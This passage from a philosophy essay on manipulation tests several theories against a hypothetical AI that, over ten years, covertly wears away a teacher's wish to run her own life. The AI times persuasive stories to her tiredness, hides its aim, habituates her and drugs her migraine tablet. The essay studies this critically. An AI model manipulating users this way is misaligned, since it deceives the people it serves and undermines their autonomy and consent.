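James hides his interest in the inheritance too, or at least Jacques seems unaware of it, so in all three cases the person giving good arguments has a concealed purpose. Suppose instead that the AI told Ruth it hoped to talk her out of minding who decides, would use only true premises, and would answer any question fully. Few people would then call its arguments manipulative, however well they worked. So secrecy seems to explain much of why Gorin's examples look like manipulation. His criticism still has force, because a defender of the view he criticizes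 has to say that someone's reason was subverted even though she made no error with the information she had.

In "rational manipulation", a sincere persuader holds back a fact that might mislead. According to Breakey, this is worse in one respect than a catchy jingle, because it works by "infiltrating our rational process itself". The listener can't protect herself by taking a deep breath and thinking harder, since she is missing a fact. A sound argument can therefore subvert someone's reason through what it omits. This supports Gorin's claim about sound arguments, but it also means the account he attacks can accommodate some of them.

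Breakey does not require speakers to mention everything. Someone short of time may put the strongest points first, and giving prominence to some evidence is not rational manipulation. But he thinks lack of time stops being an excuse in long or repeated discussions, and the AI talks to Ruth for ten years. If it never mentions that some people regret handing over their finances, because it expects her to give this too much weight, it manipulates her. It would still be manipulating her if it put the fact in small print for the same reason.

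The AI also doesn't tell Ruth that it wants her to stop minding. At thirty-eight, she would surely be more cautious if she knew. If the AI withholds this because it thinks knowing it would lead her to the wrong conclusion, it comes close to meeting Breakey's definition, even when each of its arguments about pensions is complete. The definition also requires that the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. People expect one-sided arguments from a salesman or a lawyer, but nothing has warned Ruth to expect them from the AI.

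Being right would not excuse an AI for manipulating people. Breakey thinks that even a persuader who is always right can fail to respect a listener's consent, her rationality and her claim to govern her own life. He might make exceptions for rare, urgent cases with very high stakes, but a badly managed pension would not qualify.

Even complete and open arguments can be unwelcome. George Tsai argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic if it comes from distrust of her ability to weigh what is good for her. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees that such persuasion can be objectionable, but argues that this is because it goes against the person's will. Ruth might resent the AI's arguments for either reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man who keeps offering rational arguments to someone who has made clear she doesn't want them. He is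 trying to influence her too much, but he does not seem to be manipulating her.

A looser definition would also cover this kind of persistence. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) gives one that resembles Sunstein's, but its test is whether an influence respects the victim's capacity for reflective choice, not whether it engages that capacity enough. Tsai's argument implies that an AI could engage Ruth's reason fully and still not respect it. But to apply this definition, we need to know what respect requires, and people who disagree about the AI's arguments are likely to disagree about that too.

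### Habituation and ordinary feelings

Habituation is the hardest method to judge. Each time Ruth hands over a task, she can think about it and has a good reason, such as a free evening. But nobody asks her to give up her desire for self-rule, and she never decides to. It fades because of decisions she made for other reasons.

Rewarding Ruth with a free evening whenever she lets the AI decide something looks a little like conditioning. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) includes a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped towards the door. Before long he was lecturing from the hallway. Noggle counts this as manipulation, and someone might understandably say the same of the AI's rewards.

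However, the behavior Skinner's students rewarded had no connection to the reward, since standing in a hallway does not make a lecture more interesting. Handing over the bills, by contrast, does save Ruth an evening, and by doing it she learns how much time her independence used to take up. Adjusting one's preferences in light of new information is one of the rational capacities on Gorin's list.

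One way to tell learning from conditioning is to ask whether new facts would change the person's preference. Ruth might discover that her free evenings came from a lighter timetable at school, and that the AI was saving her no time. If she would then want to pay her own bills again, her preference was still responding to reasons. If she would not, because she had simply lost interest in who paid them, something other than learning had taken place. The story suggests that both happened to her. She prefers the arrangement because it is better, and she has also stopped seeing why anyone would mind it.

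A strict defender could say that any influence that changes a desire without reasoning bypasses reason. By that standard, the fading of Ruth's desire would be objectionable, but so would many influences that few people object to. Graphic pictures of smokers' lungs can change what people want without telling them anything new. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks another person to imagine being on the receiving end, and the feeling this produces often sways them more than any inference does. It's hard to believe that all such appeals are manipulative.

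The defender could reply that some feelings are responses to reasons. Fear is a fitting response to lung cancer, so a frightening picture can help a smoker see the danger properly. But pleasure is also a fitting response to a free evening, so if fitting feelings count as part of reason, habituation seems not to bypass reason either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects more generally that once some emotional appeals count as rational, we still need to know which ones are manipulative, and that is nearly the question that the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to answer.

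A more promising reply is that an influence bypasses reason if it changes one of a person's basic values without the person reasoning about that value. The pictures appeal to a smoker's existing wish to stay alive, whereas habituation removes a value by which Ruth would have judged the change. But suppose a woman takes a shy friend to choir practice every week, hoping he will come to enjoy company, and after a year he does. Most people would call her a good friend, even though she changed something basic in him through pleasant experiences and he never considered the merits of being sociable.

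Ruth's desire for self-rule probably had a similar origin. Perhaps her parents let her make her own decisions and were pleased when she did. If pleasant experience is an improper way to lose a desire, it should also be an improper way to acquire one, and then the AI has removed a desire that was itself improperly acquired. So if the account is made strict enough to rule out habituation, it also rules out much of upbringing and friendship. Those who think the AI differs from the friend at choir practice need to point to something else, such as its secrecy, its purpose or its power over a whole town.

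### Gorin's exception

Gorin does not think an AI always acts wrongly when it manipulates. He says the doctor's manipulation of her depressed patient is not even pro tanto wrong, both because the patient does not respond well enough to reasons and because the manipulation aims at behaviour that is supported by good reasons from the patient's own point of view.

Ruth at thirty-eight doesn't seem to meet either condition. She wanted to find her own flat, so it made sense to turn down a good one her brother had found, though someone might call that a poor response to reasons. She manages her pension badly because she lacks skill, and she would presumably listen to anyone who showed her a better fund. Unlike the depressed patient, she can act on her own judgement and does so all the time.

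She does want a secure pension and more free time, and these are her own reasons for handing over. But by the desires she had at thirty-eight, the earlier sum came out against it. Her reasons support handing over at forty-eight only because the AI has removed her reason against it. The patient's case is different, because the patient's considered judgement favoured the choice before the doctor said anything.

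The exception might apply to one of Ruth's neighbours. Suppose he has long wanted someone else to handle his bills but panics whenever he tries to hand them over. An AI that gradually made this easier would be helping him do what he already thought best.

Gorin offers these conditions in a short note to explain a single case, so failing to meet them does not prove that the AI wrongs Ruth. Cohen goes further in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, arguing that manipulation as such is not pro tanto wrong, because neither deception nor exploitation nor disrespect for autonomy is present in every case. On his view, a critic of the AI would have to show that its method had such a feature.

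### The five methods

The table applies Gorin's four readings to Ruth, using the ends she had at thirty-eight. It assumes that the AI is right about what she has reason to do and that, when the AI uses argument, it withholds nothing she would consider relevant.

| Method | Does not engage her reason | Actively interferes with it | Hinders it in serving her own ends | Hinders its response to objective reasons |
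|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | No | No | No | No |
| Selection | No | No | Yes, if timing and framing made the difference | No |
| Habituation | Not when she hands over tasks, but the desire fades without reasoning | No | Doubtful, since each step also serves her ends | No |
| Direct alteration | Yes | No | Yes | Only if replacing reason counts as hindering it |
| Disclosed programme | As in habituation, but she can first reason about whether to take part | No | Not if she agrees to the change | No |

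**Direct alteration** is manipulation on this account. Ruth takes the tablet for her migraines, and the change in her desire never depends on anything she thinks.

The AI's selection of stories is manipulation to the extent that Ruth would have decided differently if it had presented the same material fairly. This would be a matter of degree, since some of the stories would have impressed her anyway.

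Habituation is not manipulation under any definition that also excludes ordinary friendship and upbringing. The gradual loss of the desire for self-rule, which Ruth never considered, is the part that looks most like bypassing her reason.

The **disclosed programme** has a better defence, because Ruth can use her reason to decide whether to undergo the change. Openness alone is not enough, since habituation could work even on people who know about it. Cohen describes a daughter who sees through her mother's guilt trips and gives in to them anyway, and patients who benefit from placebo pills even though their doctors have told them what the pills are. If Ruth left the box blank because she had thought about the leaflet and agreed with it, the AI did not bypass her reason. If she left it blank because that was easiest, the programme is closer to ordinary habituation.

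**Argument** is not manipulation on this account as long as the AI is frank with Ruth. If it leaves out facts she would have wanted to weigh, including that it is trying to change what she cares about, a defender who accepts Breakey's reasoning should say that it subverts her reason even though its statements are true.

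## Does it work in secret or play on a weakness?

In four of the five versions, Ruth doesn't know that the AI wants her to stop minding who decides. Some philosophers think that hiding an influence from people is what makes it manipulative. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, in which the manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how she decides. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her. A poster that Ruth walks past without reading isn't covert, because she could notice it just by looking up.

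People who are coerced usually know it, and they resent the limits on their options. People who discover that someone has manipulated them feel "played", according to Susser and colleagues, because they didn't understand their own motives at the time. A lie can have this effect, and so can a well-chosen moment. Susser and colleagues would object to a psychiatrist who advertised to people he suspected of depression, only when they felt worst. The AI's Sunday stories work in much the same way. Ruth sees them and probably knows that the AI picks them, but she doesn't know that it waits until she has a pile of marking.

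Good intentions make no difference to this definition. Susser and colleagues imagine a well-meaning manipulator who subtly gets a man to eat better and exercise. The man is healthier, but he no longer understands why he acts as he does. They add that someone whose lifelong bad habit suddenly disappeared would be pleased but might also be suspicious. Ruth's desire for self-rule fades over ten years, so no sudden change gives her reason to wonder what happened.

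### What exactly is hidden?

In habituation, Ruth knows that the AI pays her bills, and she likes the free evenings this gives her. She doesn't notice that each free evening also makes her care a little less about deciding, or that the AI is counting on this.

An older account by the political theorist Alan Ware describes this kind of influence well. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) lists its four conditions. The manipulator changes the target's "tastes, lifestyle, values", her choices, or her reasons for those choices. He does this by restricting her alternatives or structuring how she chooses among them. She doesn't know or doesn't understand how he is affecting her choices. Finally, a moral agent in his position would normally be responsible for the results. The AI changes one of Ruth's values by making it steadily easier to hand decisions over than to make them herself, and she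 doesn't understand its effect on her. Ware's last condition requires only that a moral agent in the AI's position would normally be responsible, so the AI need not be a moral agent itself.

It is less clear whether Ruth could easily have found out. If she had asked the AI why it was so keen to take over the bills, and it had answered honestly, she would have known. But she would have had to think to ask. Susser and colleagues point out that once people get used to a technology, they stop noticing it and attend only to what it gives them. So Ruth would have been more likely to ask in the first month than in the fifth year.

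Other philosophers think that the influence can be obvious as long as the intention behind it is hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Radim Belohrad's claim that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from her real ones. In Gregory Whitfield's version, the manipulator tries to make someone want or do something other than what he thinks she wants, and his methods obscure his intentions and let him deny them. A hidden intention matters because a person who doesn't know what someone is after may see no need to consider resisting.

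Whitfield's definition fits habituation better than Belohrad's does. The AI intends to give Ruth a free evening, so the intention it projects is genuine, though incomplete. It also knows that she wants to decide for herself, and it is trying to change that desire. If she became suspicious, it could truthfully say that it was only helping with the bills.

Hiding something can make even good advice manipulative. In an example from Cohen, Michael thinks Rachel should stop looking for a job and take a master's degree. His advice is excellent, he gives it for her sake, and he plans to do the same himself. But Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his plans and speaks without enthusiasm. Cohen thinks Michael is acting manipulatively, although he is only trying to stop her from rejecting good advice for a bad reason.

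Like Rachel, Ruth tends to distrust anything that other people find for her, as her brother found out when he offered her the flat. Suppose the AI, for that reason, left the pension comparison where she would come across it herself. Even if every figure in it were correct, the AI would be doing what Michael did.

### Manipulation in plain view

The usual objection to these accounts is that people often manipulate others openly. A teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide the nagging or the aim, and friends who pressure someone to smoke make it obvious what they want.

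In one of Klenk's examples, borrowed from Anne Barnhill, Mike doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, a marketing expert called Zaire is approaching thirty and starts to see adverts for baby products. She has never planned to have children, knows exactly how the targeting works, and does her best to ignore the adverts, but she begins to have doubts. Her case is the closest to Ruth's, because a steady influence is wearing away a settled preference.

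A manipulator can announce his plan. Noggle retells Rudinow's story of Smith, who fights with his wife and then asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him. When the admitting officer refuses, Smith says that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later the police bring him back, and the clinic admits him. Smith deceived the police, who believed they had talked him down, but he had told the admitting officer his plan. Noggle would call his treatment of the officer situational manipulation, because it worked by changing her situation rather than her state of mind.

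Susser and colleagues suspect that in most apparent cases of open manipulation, someone has tried and failed to hide what he was doing. They say that a target who knows about the influence can take it into account like anything else. This may be true of a clumsy flatterer, but Mike isn't hiding anything. They argue elsewhere that a person who knows about the influence either can't resist it, in which case it is coercion, or can resist it and acts on a bad reason. Neither description fits Zaire, because nobody forces her and an advert for a pram gives her no reason to have a child.

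Klenk also argues, more theoretically, that if manipulation has to be hidden, then it would not have been manipulation had the target uncovered it. Suppose the AI treats Ruth and her neighbour exactly the same way, but in the fourth year the neighbour happens to read an article that makes her realise what is going on. On this view, the AI is manipulating Ruth but not the neighbour. Klenk thinks that whether someone manipulates should depend on what he does, not on whether his target gets lucky. He also worries that, if this view were right, targets would seem to have a duty to see through manipulators, and governments would educate the public when they ought to restrain the culprits.

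This argument is weaker than it looks, because many verbs depend on the other person in the same way. A man who tells a lie that nobody believes has lied, but he hasn't deceived anyone. Similarly, the AI might act manipulatively towards both women and succeed in manipulating only Ruth. Klenk is sympathetic to this kind of distinction, but he thinks the hidden-influence account can't use it because that account is about the manipulator's behaviour.

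His examples are a stronger objection. They suggest that manipulation can be done openly. He adds that some hidden influence isn't manipulation: a patient may not notice the nurse who assists at her operation, but the nurse isn't manipulating her. Susser and colleagues can reply that the nurse isn't trying to hide, but they have no equally good answer to the Zaire example.

### What would the AI have to tell her?

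Secrecy might still be enough to make some influences manipulative, even if others are manipulative without it. Alan Strudler suggests that changing someone's behaviour is manipulation if it happens through a chain of events that works only because she is unaware of it. We can test for this by asking whether the influence would still work if she knew.

The political theorists Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea propose a stricter test, with two conditions that an influence must meet to avoid being manipulative. The influencer must offer only reasons that she thinks support the conclusion, though she may have other reasons against it. She must also intend to give relevant and truthful information, and must not hide anything that bears on her intentions. A tax office that tells late payers that nine out of ten people pay on time can meet both conditions, if the figure is true and the officials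 think it is a good reason to pay. The AI's arguments about Ruth's pension meet the first condition but not the second, because the AI doesn't tell her what effect it hopes they will have on her.

Many influences don't offer any evident reasons. Dowding and Oprea count a cafeteria's placing salad at eye level as at least mildly manipulative unless the cafeteria explains why it does so. To judge how manipulative such an influence is, they use a "hypothetical disclosure test". They imagine the influencer honestly stating what she is doing and why, then ask how embarrassed she would be to say it and whether the target would feel manipulated on hearing it. The cafeteria could put up a notice about the salad without much embarrassment, but a supermarket would be less willing to explain that it sells its eye-level shelf to the highest bidder.

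The table sets out what the AI would have to tell Ruth, and adds Strudler's question.

| Method | What the AI would have to tell Ruth | Would it still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | It picks the arguments most likely to persuade her, and hopes she will stop minding who decides | Probably, though she might resist out of annoyance |
| Selection | It saves stories of relief for Sunday evenings because she is tired then | Less well, since she could wait until Saturday or ask for other stories |
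| Habituation | It expects the free evenings to wear away her wish to decide | Quite possibly, since the evenings would be just as pleasant |
| Direct alteration | Her migraine tablet contains an ingredient that weakens the desire | Only if she went on taking the tablet |
| Disclosed programme | Nothing that the leaflet leaves out | Yes |

Asking whether the AI would be embarrassed doesn't help much here. The AI is sincere and is right about Ruth's welfare, so it has little to be embarrassed about, and fanatics are rarely embarrassed either.

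Strudler's question is more useful, but an influence that still works after it is disclosed may be manipulative too. Zaire knows about the adverts and they work anyway. Dowding and Oprea discuss a similar case, in which a Twitter user knows that the site's algorithm promotes posts that play on her emotions. She still feels manipulated, because she disagrees with the purpose and can't override the effect. If the AI told Ruth how habituation worked, she would be in much the same position. She could avoid its effect on her only by refusing the free evenings.

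An influence can also fail the test for reasons that don't count against it. Rachel would have rejected Michael's advice if he had been open about his plans, and Ruth might reject a sound argument just because she knew the AI wanted her to accept it. In that case, disclosure would leave her worse informed about pensions. But it doesn't follow that the AI should say nothing. It could tell her what it was hoping for and put up with her annoyance.

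### Telling someone over ten years

A cafeteria can disclose its methods with a notice by the till, because the influence and the choice happen within a minute of each other. But Ruth's change happens over ten years, in thousands of small steps.

Susser and colleagues argue that telling people someone is manipulating them is not enough to protect them, because they also need to know who is doing it, how, and why. A short notice leaves out important details, while a full one overwhelms the reader. The AI could briefly explain any one step to Ruth, for example by saying it will now order the shopping and save her forty minutes. But that explanation would be inadequate, because she needs to know where the steps lead over the next ten years, including that by forty-eight she will probably not care who runs her life.

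It also matters when Ruth hears this. Suppose the AI says nothing for six years and then sends everyone a complete and honest account. Ruth reads it with mild interest and goes back to her marking. The influence is no longer hidden, and she could stop it if she wanted to. But at thirty-eight she would have been furious, and six years of hidden influence have shaped how she takes the news.

Repeated notices have a similar problem. A yearly reminder protects Ruth only if she cares about what it says, and she cares less each year until she doesn't care at all. The reminders therefore become useless at about the time she has changed the most. When she minds half as much as she did at the start, for example, learning this will bother her about half as much as it would have then.

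The AI should therefore tell her at the beginning, while she still has the desire that would lead her to object. It could also ask her then what she would want to happen if she stopped caring, and show her the answer every year. At forty-eight she might well think her younger self was making a fuss, but she would at least know what she used to think. Disclosure alone can't settle the harder question of whether her consent at thirty-eight could decide the matter for her at forty-eight.

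The disclosed programme does most of this, because the AI announces it while Ruth still minds losing self-rule. If the leaflet said only that the AI would "support residents with everyday decisions", the programme would be disclosed in name only.

### Pressure and weak spots

On Rudinow's account, manipulation need not be secret. He first proposed that a person attempts to manipulate someone if and only if he tries to influence her behaviour by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness of hers. He later dropped pressure from the list because he decided that it is manipulative only when it targets a weakness that the manipulator supposes will leave her unable to resist.

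Rudinow thought that people seldom know each other's weaknesses well enough to use them without deception. "Weaknesses are rarely displayed; they are betrayed," he wrote. Susser and colleagues, who quote this passage, think that technology has since removed the obstacle, because people's devices record so much about them. The AI has years of information about Ruth's Sundays and may know better than she does when her resolve will fail.

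Others think pressure can be manipulative even when it doesn't exploit any special weakness. In Faden, Beauchamp and King's example, a patient takes a drug to avoid upsetting his doctor. He could refuse it, but that would be awkward. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say that influence starts to become manipulative when the influencer no longer mainly wants to convince someone in good faith and instead engineers her agreement by putting pressure on her motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most of these writers claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

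Ruth is under little pressure. The AI doesn't show displeasure when she does her own shopping, and habituation makes one option easier without making the other harder. After five years, though, taking the bills back would mean giving up free evenings she had come to rely on. The disclosed programme might involve some pressure from the neighbours, especially if the leaflet mentioned how many had already agreed.

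Michael Cholbi describes something closer to what happens on Sunday evenings. He draws on ego depletion, the idea that resisting temptation uses up a person's capacity to resist. Psychologists dispute how real this effect is, but most people have agreed to something late at night that they would have refused in the morning. Cholbi suggests that a manipulator can wear people down until they form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. His account would fit Ruth if she signed over her finances on a Sunday night and regretted it on Monday, but it doesn't fit her at forty-eight, because by then the AI has changed her considered values too and she has no regrets.

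### Is liking an easy life a weakness?

Selection and habituation rely on Ruth liking an easy life, getting tired of making choices, and trusting an adviser that has been right before. People will disagree about whether these ordinary tendencies are weaknesses.

The AI might think that liking ease is sensible and that Ruth's real weakness is turning down good flats. Rudinow's definition refers to a *supposed* weakness, which seems to mean one the manipulator thinks his target has. If so, an AI with this opinion of Ruth would not be manipulating her unless it deceived her, because it would not think it was playing on a weakness. But a flatterer who believes that vanity is a virtue is still manipulating people. In any case, the AI can't use this defence for the Sundays, since it waits until Ruth is tired because she is easier to sway then.

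Trust is harder to classify. Most of what anyone knows comes from trusting other people, and it would be silly to ignore an adviser with an excellent record. But the AI earned Ruth's trust by being right about pensions and holidays. That record is poor evidence about how much she should care who chooses them, even if the AI is right about that too. A sensible habit can become a weakness when someone uses it to settle a question it isn't suited to.

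If we avoided these judgements by counting any predictable feature of human psychology as a vulnerability, all influence would exploit vulnerabilities. The AI's arguments work because Ruth predictably responds to evidence, and a friend who takes her out after a bad week relies on the predictable effects of company. Patricia Greenspan observes that people more often endorse an element of manipulation within families and other close relationships, such as when cheering up a friend. That is reasonable for some kindnesses, but a definition under which all of them are exploitation can't explain what is wrong with the Sunday stories.

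One could instead count only defects as weaknesses, such as biases that regularly lead people into error. Susser and colleagues come close to this when they distinguish nudges that exploit vulnerabilities from nudges that correct them, although they also count a person's particular fears, hopes and money troubles as vulnerabilities. If only defects count, a benevolent AI may not need to exploit any weakness. It could drop the Sunday timing and rely on Ruth's enjoyment of free evenings, which isn't a defect, and her desire for self-rule would still fade.

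It seems better to ask what the target would want her answer to a particular question to depend on. At thirty-eight, Ruth is happy to choose a supermarket by what is easiest, but she would not want convenience to determine whether she cares about running her own life. By this standard, habituation exploits her liking for ease, because the AI uses her answers to many small questions to settle a large one it never asks her. The pension figures don't exploit a weakness, since she would want evidence to affect her view.

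This standard has drawbacks. Under it, a man who believed that no feeling should ever influence him could accuse anyone who smiled at him of exploitation. We also have to use the standard Ruth held at thirty-eight, because by forty-eight she no longer cares what the question depends on.

### Which methods are secret, and which exploit her?

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation must be secret and exploit a weakness, whereas Rudinow requires only that it deceive or play on a weakness. Selection is manipulation on either view, since Ruth doesn't know why the stories arrive when they do, and they work better because she is tired.

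Direct alteration is certainly secret. Ruth teaches chemistry and could read a list of ingredients, but she would have no reason to suspect that one of them affects how much she values her independence. It is less obvious that the tablet exploits a vulnerability in how she decides, because it doesn't work through her decisions. Rudinow's definition covers this case more easily, since the AI lets her believe that she is taking something only for her migraines.

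In habituation, the AI hides its purpose but not its steps. This is manipulation on Whitfield's account. It also fits Susser and colleagues' definition if Ruth couldn't easily have discovered the purpose and her liking for ease counts as a vulnerability, which it does by the standard she held at thirty-eight.

Argument is the easiest method to fix. If the AI hides what it hopes to achieve, accounts based on hidden intentions count against it, as does Dowding and Oprea's second condition. Telling Ruth its aim removes the secrecy. She could then complain of exploitation only if the AI chose arguments for their effect on a weakness, for instance by returning to poverty in old age because she is unusually afraid of it.

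The disclosed programme isn't secret, as long as the leaflet is frank about where the programme leads. But it still uses Ruth's liking for ease to weaken her desire for self-rule. The exemption box may exploit her too, because people tend to stick with the default, and the AI has made taking part the default. The AI could remove this objection by asking people to tick a box to join. To answer the objection to the evenings, it would need Ruth to agree that her liking for ease may change how much she cares about deciding for herself. Leaving the exemption box blank is weak evidence that she has agreed to this.

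## Does it lead people into a mistake?

Hiding a purpose from someone and waiting until she is tired are both good ways to lead her into a mistake, and several philosophers think the mistake is what makes an influence manipulative. In *Manipulative Actions*, Robert Noggle compares a manipulator to someone who adjusts a person's "psychological levers" of belief, desire and emotion. He argues that each lever has ideal settings, which people normally try to reach, and that a manipulator tries to move someone further from them than she already is.

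Noggle's ideals are fairly ordinary. Beliefs should be true, and someone making a decision should attend to everything that is true and relevant to it, and to nothing else. Her desires should match her beliefs about what she has most reason to do. Her emotions should fit the situation and make things stand out only as much as they deserve. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are discussing their holiday plans. Jack wants to spend the holidays with his family, so he reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, hoping that anxiety will make her easier to bully. Jill has good reason to be anxious about layoffs, but they have nothing to do with the holidays.

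Iago, the villain of Shakespeare's *Othello*, does nearly all of this to one man. He drops hints about Othello's wife, Desdemona, and makes a mislaid handkerchief look like evidence, until Othello believes she has been unfaithful. He also stirs up Othello's jealousy, and Othello kills Desdemona. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that gaslighting fits too, because its target is mistaken about how reliable her own judgement is.

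These cases are clear because nobody disagrees about what the mistake is. Desdemona is faithful, Iago knows it, and Othello would badly have wanted to know it in time. In Ruth's case, people can agree on every fact about her pension and still disagree about whether she is making a mistake when she stops caring who runs it. So whether the AI has led her into a mistake depends on whose standard we use.

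### Bad reasons and weak wills

Claudia Mills defines manipulation slightly differently, as knowingly passing off bad reasons as good ones. Noggle objects that people who manipulate desires and emotions often don't offer any reasons. In habituation, likewise, the AI gives Ruth no reason to stop minding who decides. On Mills's definition, the AI manipulates Ruth if it argues dishonestly, but not if it offers her free evenings or drugs her tablet.

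Jason Hanna's definition is broader. He suggests that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational means that affect "the target's deliberation for the worse". This could include habituation, because at forty-eight Ruth no longer considers something she used to weigh whenever anyone offered to decide for her. But this makes her deliberation worse, and not just shorter, only if she ought to consider it.

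Nagging and emotional blackmail are a problem for all these views because they can work without giving anyone a false belief or an unfitting emotion. Noggle replies in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), and later in a 2025 book, that such pressure works only if the target acts akratically, that is, against her own better judgement. A father who gives in to nagging for a phone buys it while still thinking that he shouldn't. Acting akratically is a mistake, like having a false belief, so Noggle can define all manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. He calls this the Mistake Account.

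Not all pressure seems to work like this. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes Mark, a horrible cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. Klenk uses the example against Noggle's 1996 account, but it is also awkward for the Mistake Account. Carola may reasonably conclude that eating the lunch is the best thing to do, and then she isn't acting against her judgement.

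Habituation probably involves a good deal of weakness of will. In the third year, say, Ruth thinks she ought to choose the summer holiday herself, but she lets the AI do it. So in the early years she makes many small mistakes of the kind Noggle has in mind. By the tenth year she no longer thinks she ought to choose. Her judgement then agrees with what she does, and the only mistake she could still be making is her indifference itself.

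### By the AI's own standard

In 1996 Noggle considered three standards: what is really ideal for the target, what she thinks is ideal, and what the influencer thinks is ideal for her. He chose the influencer's view, for two reasons. The first is the parallel with lying. A man who says what he believes isn't lying, even if he is wrong, and a man who tries to bring someone closer to what he thinks is ideal for her isn't manipulating her, even if he is wrong. The second is that people can obey a rule against manipulation only if they can tell when they are breaking it. They can check their actions against what they themselves think is ideal, even if they have no idea what someone else thinks.

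On this view, the direction of an influence matters more than the technique. Someone who describes starving children vividly, so that a listener will care about them as much as the speaker thinks she should, isn't manipulating the listener. Noggle also accepts the uncomfortable result that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears does something very bad but doesn't manipulate anyone, because he thinks the fears are justified. When Gillian Brock suggested sincere advertisers as a counterexample, Noggle replied that their sincerity was the reason not to call them manipulative, though their methods might be wrong in other ways.

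An AI that sincerely thought Ruth cared too much about deciding for herself would seem to be in the same position. It could point to the good flat she turned down. But the AI in the story weakens her desire because it makes her worse off, and a desire can do that without being mistaken. A widow's grief makes her miserable but may still be exactly what she should feel. Someone who slipped a drug into her tea to stop it might do so out of kindness, without thinking her grief was an error. If the AI sees Ruth's desire as reasonable even though it makes her worse off, it is moving her away from what it considers ideal, and by Noggle's definition it is manipulating her.

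The AI might also have no opinion on whether the desire is reasonable. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, defends Noggle's 1996 approach but extends it to "bullshit", Harry Frankfurt's term for talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A similar extension would cover an AI that calculated how much worse off Ruth's desire made her but never considered whether she was right to have it.

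The tablet could lead Ruth into a mistake even if the AI thinks the desire for self-rule is overrated. Noggle's ideal is that a person's desires match *her own* beliefs about what she has reason to do, and at thirty-eight Ruth believes she has good reason to run her own life. If the tablet weakens the desire but not the belief, she will think she ought to look after her own affairs but have little desire to. The AI can foresee this, so it could deny leading her astray only by rejecting Noggle's ideal and holding, for example, that people should want whatever makes their lives go best.

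Argument avoids this problem because it changes Ruth's belief first, and her desire follows. Habituation is likely to change her desire first, as it did on that Friday in the third year. Noggle briefly discusses putting someone into a worse state to move her to a better one later. He counts this as manipulation even when it is benevolent, and says that whether it is permissible depends partly on how much the final state matters and how bad the temporary one is. A few years of mild weakness of will may not be very bad.

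The influencer's standard has an odd consequence when the influencer is an AI. Suppose two AIs weaken two towns' desire for self-rule in exactly the same way, but one thinks people ought to care about self-rule and the other thinks they care too much. By this standard, only the first would be manipulative. A company accused of running a manipulative AI could then solve the problem by retraining the AI to change its opinions but not its behaviour.

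Noggle could reply that lying works the same way, since a sincere speaker can mislead a whole town without lying. That is true, but then the town should worry about more than whether its AI is sincere. He also admits that outsiders can rarely tell whether someone is acting manipulatively, so he would rather people examine their own intentions than blame or punish each other. This is good advice for spouses, but not much use to a council that has to supervise an AI.

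### Can a benevolent influencer aim at a mistake?

Klenk has a more general objection, about paternalistic influence. Klenk thinks a school cafeteria manager manipulates students by putting healthy food where they will take more of it. But the manager isn't trying to make them think badly. The manager wants them to eat salad, and if they choose it for a poor reason, that is at most a side effect he accepts. Gorin's doctor is an even harder case for Noggle, because her framing brought a depressed patient closer to the patient's own considered judgement. The AI likewise wants Ruth to live better and doesn't want her to go wrong.

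Noggle could say that some of these people aren't manipulating anyone. He calls non-rational influence towards the ideal "non-rational counselling", and that seems a fair description of what the doctor did.

For other cases, a better reply is that people intend their means as well as their ends. A burglar who breaks a window to get the silver intends to break the window, even though he only wants the silver. The AI saves stories of relief for Sunday evenings because Ruth will then give relief more weight than she would on a Saturday morning. If she weighed it the same on Sundays, the timing would be pointless. If her Saturday weighing is the right one, then the AI's plan depends on her getting it wrong on Sunday. The Mistake Account makes this easier to explain, because its test is whether the influence works by inducing a mistake, whatever the influencer ultimately wants.

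The reply is less convincing for habituation. Ruth's free evenings really are as pleasant as they seem, and the AI only needs her desire for self-rule to fade while she enjoys them, which doesn't require her to overrate them. Apart from the lapses of will along the way, the AI has aimed to lead her into a mistake only if it is a mistake not to care about self-rule.

### By Ruth's own standard

Noggle rejected the target's standard partly because influencers often don't know what it is. But the AI knows Ruth's. At thirty-eight she thought people should mind if someone else arranges their lives. By that standard her indifference at forty-eight is a mistake, and the AI knowingly produced it. We can't use her standard at forty-eight to judge this, because the AI shaped it.

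But judging a change by the standards a person held before it also rules out changes that most people would welcome. Suppose a man is so ashamed of his sister's divorce that he avoids her. Then a summer of looking after her children makes him forget why the divorce mattered. By his earlier standard he has become too lenient, even if everyone else is relieved.

A fairer test would include Ruth's earlier views on how her values should change, as well as on what they should be. At thirty-eight she would have let good evidence change how much she cared about deciding, but not tiredness, a drug or, probably, convenience. By this standard, the AI's honest arguments don't lead her into a mistake even if they succeed, because she doesn't consider it a mistake to be convinced by evidence. The brother might well have accepted that he could learn something from spending time with the children.

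### By an objective standard

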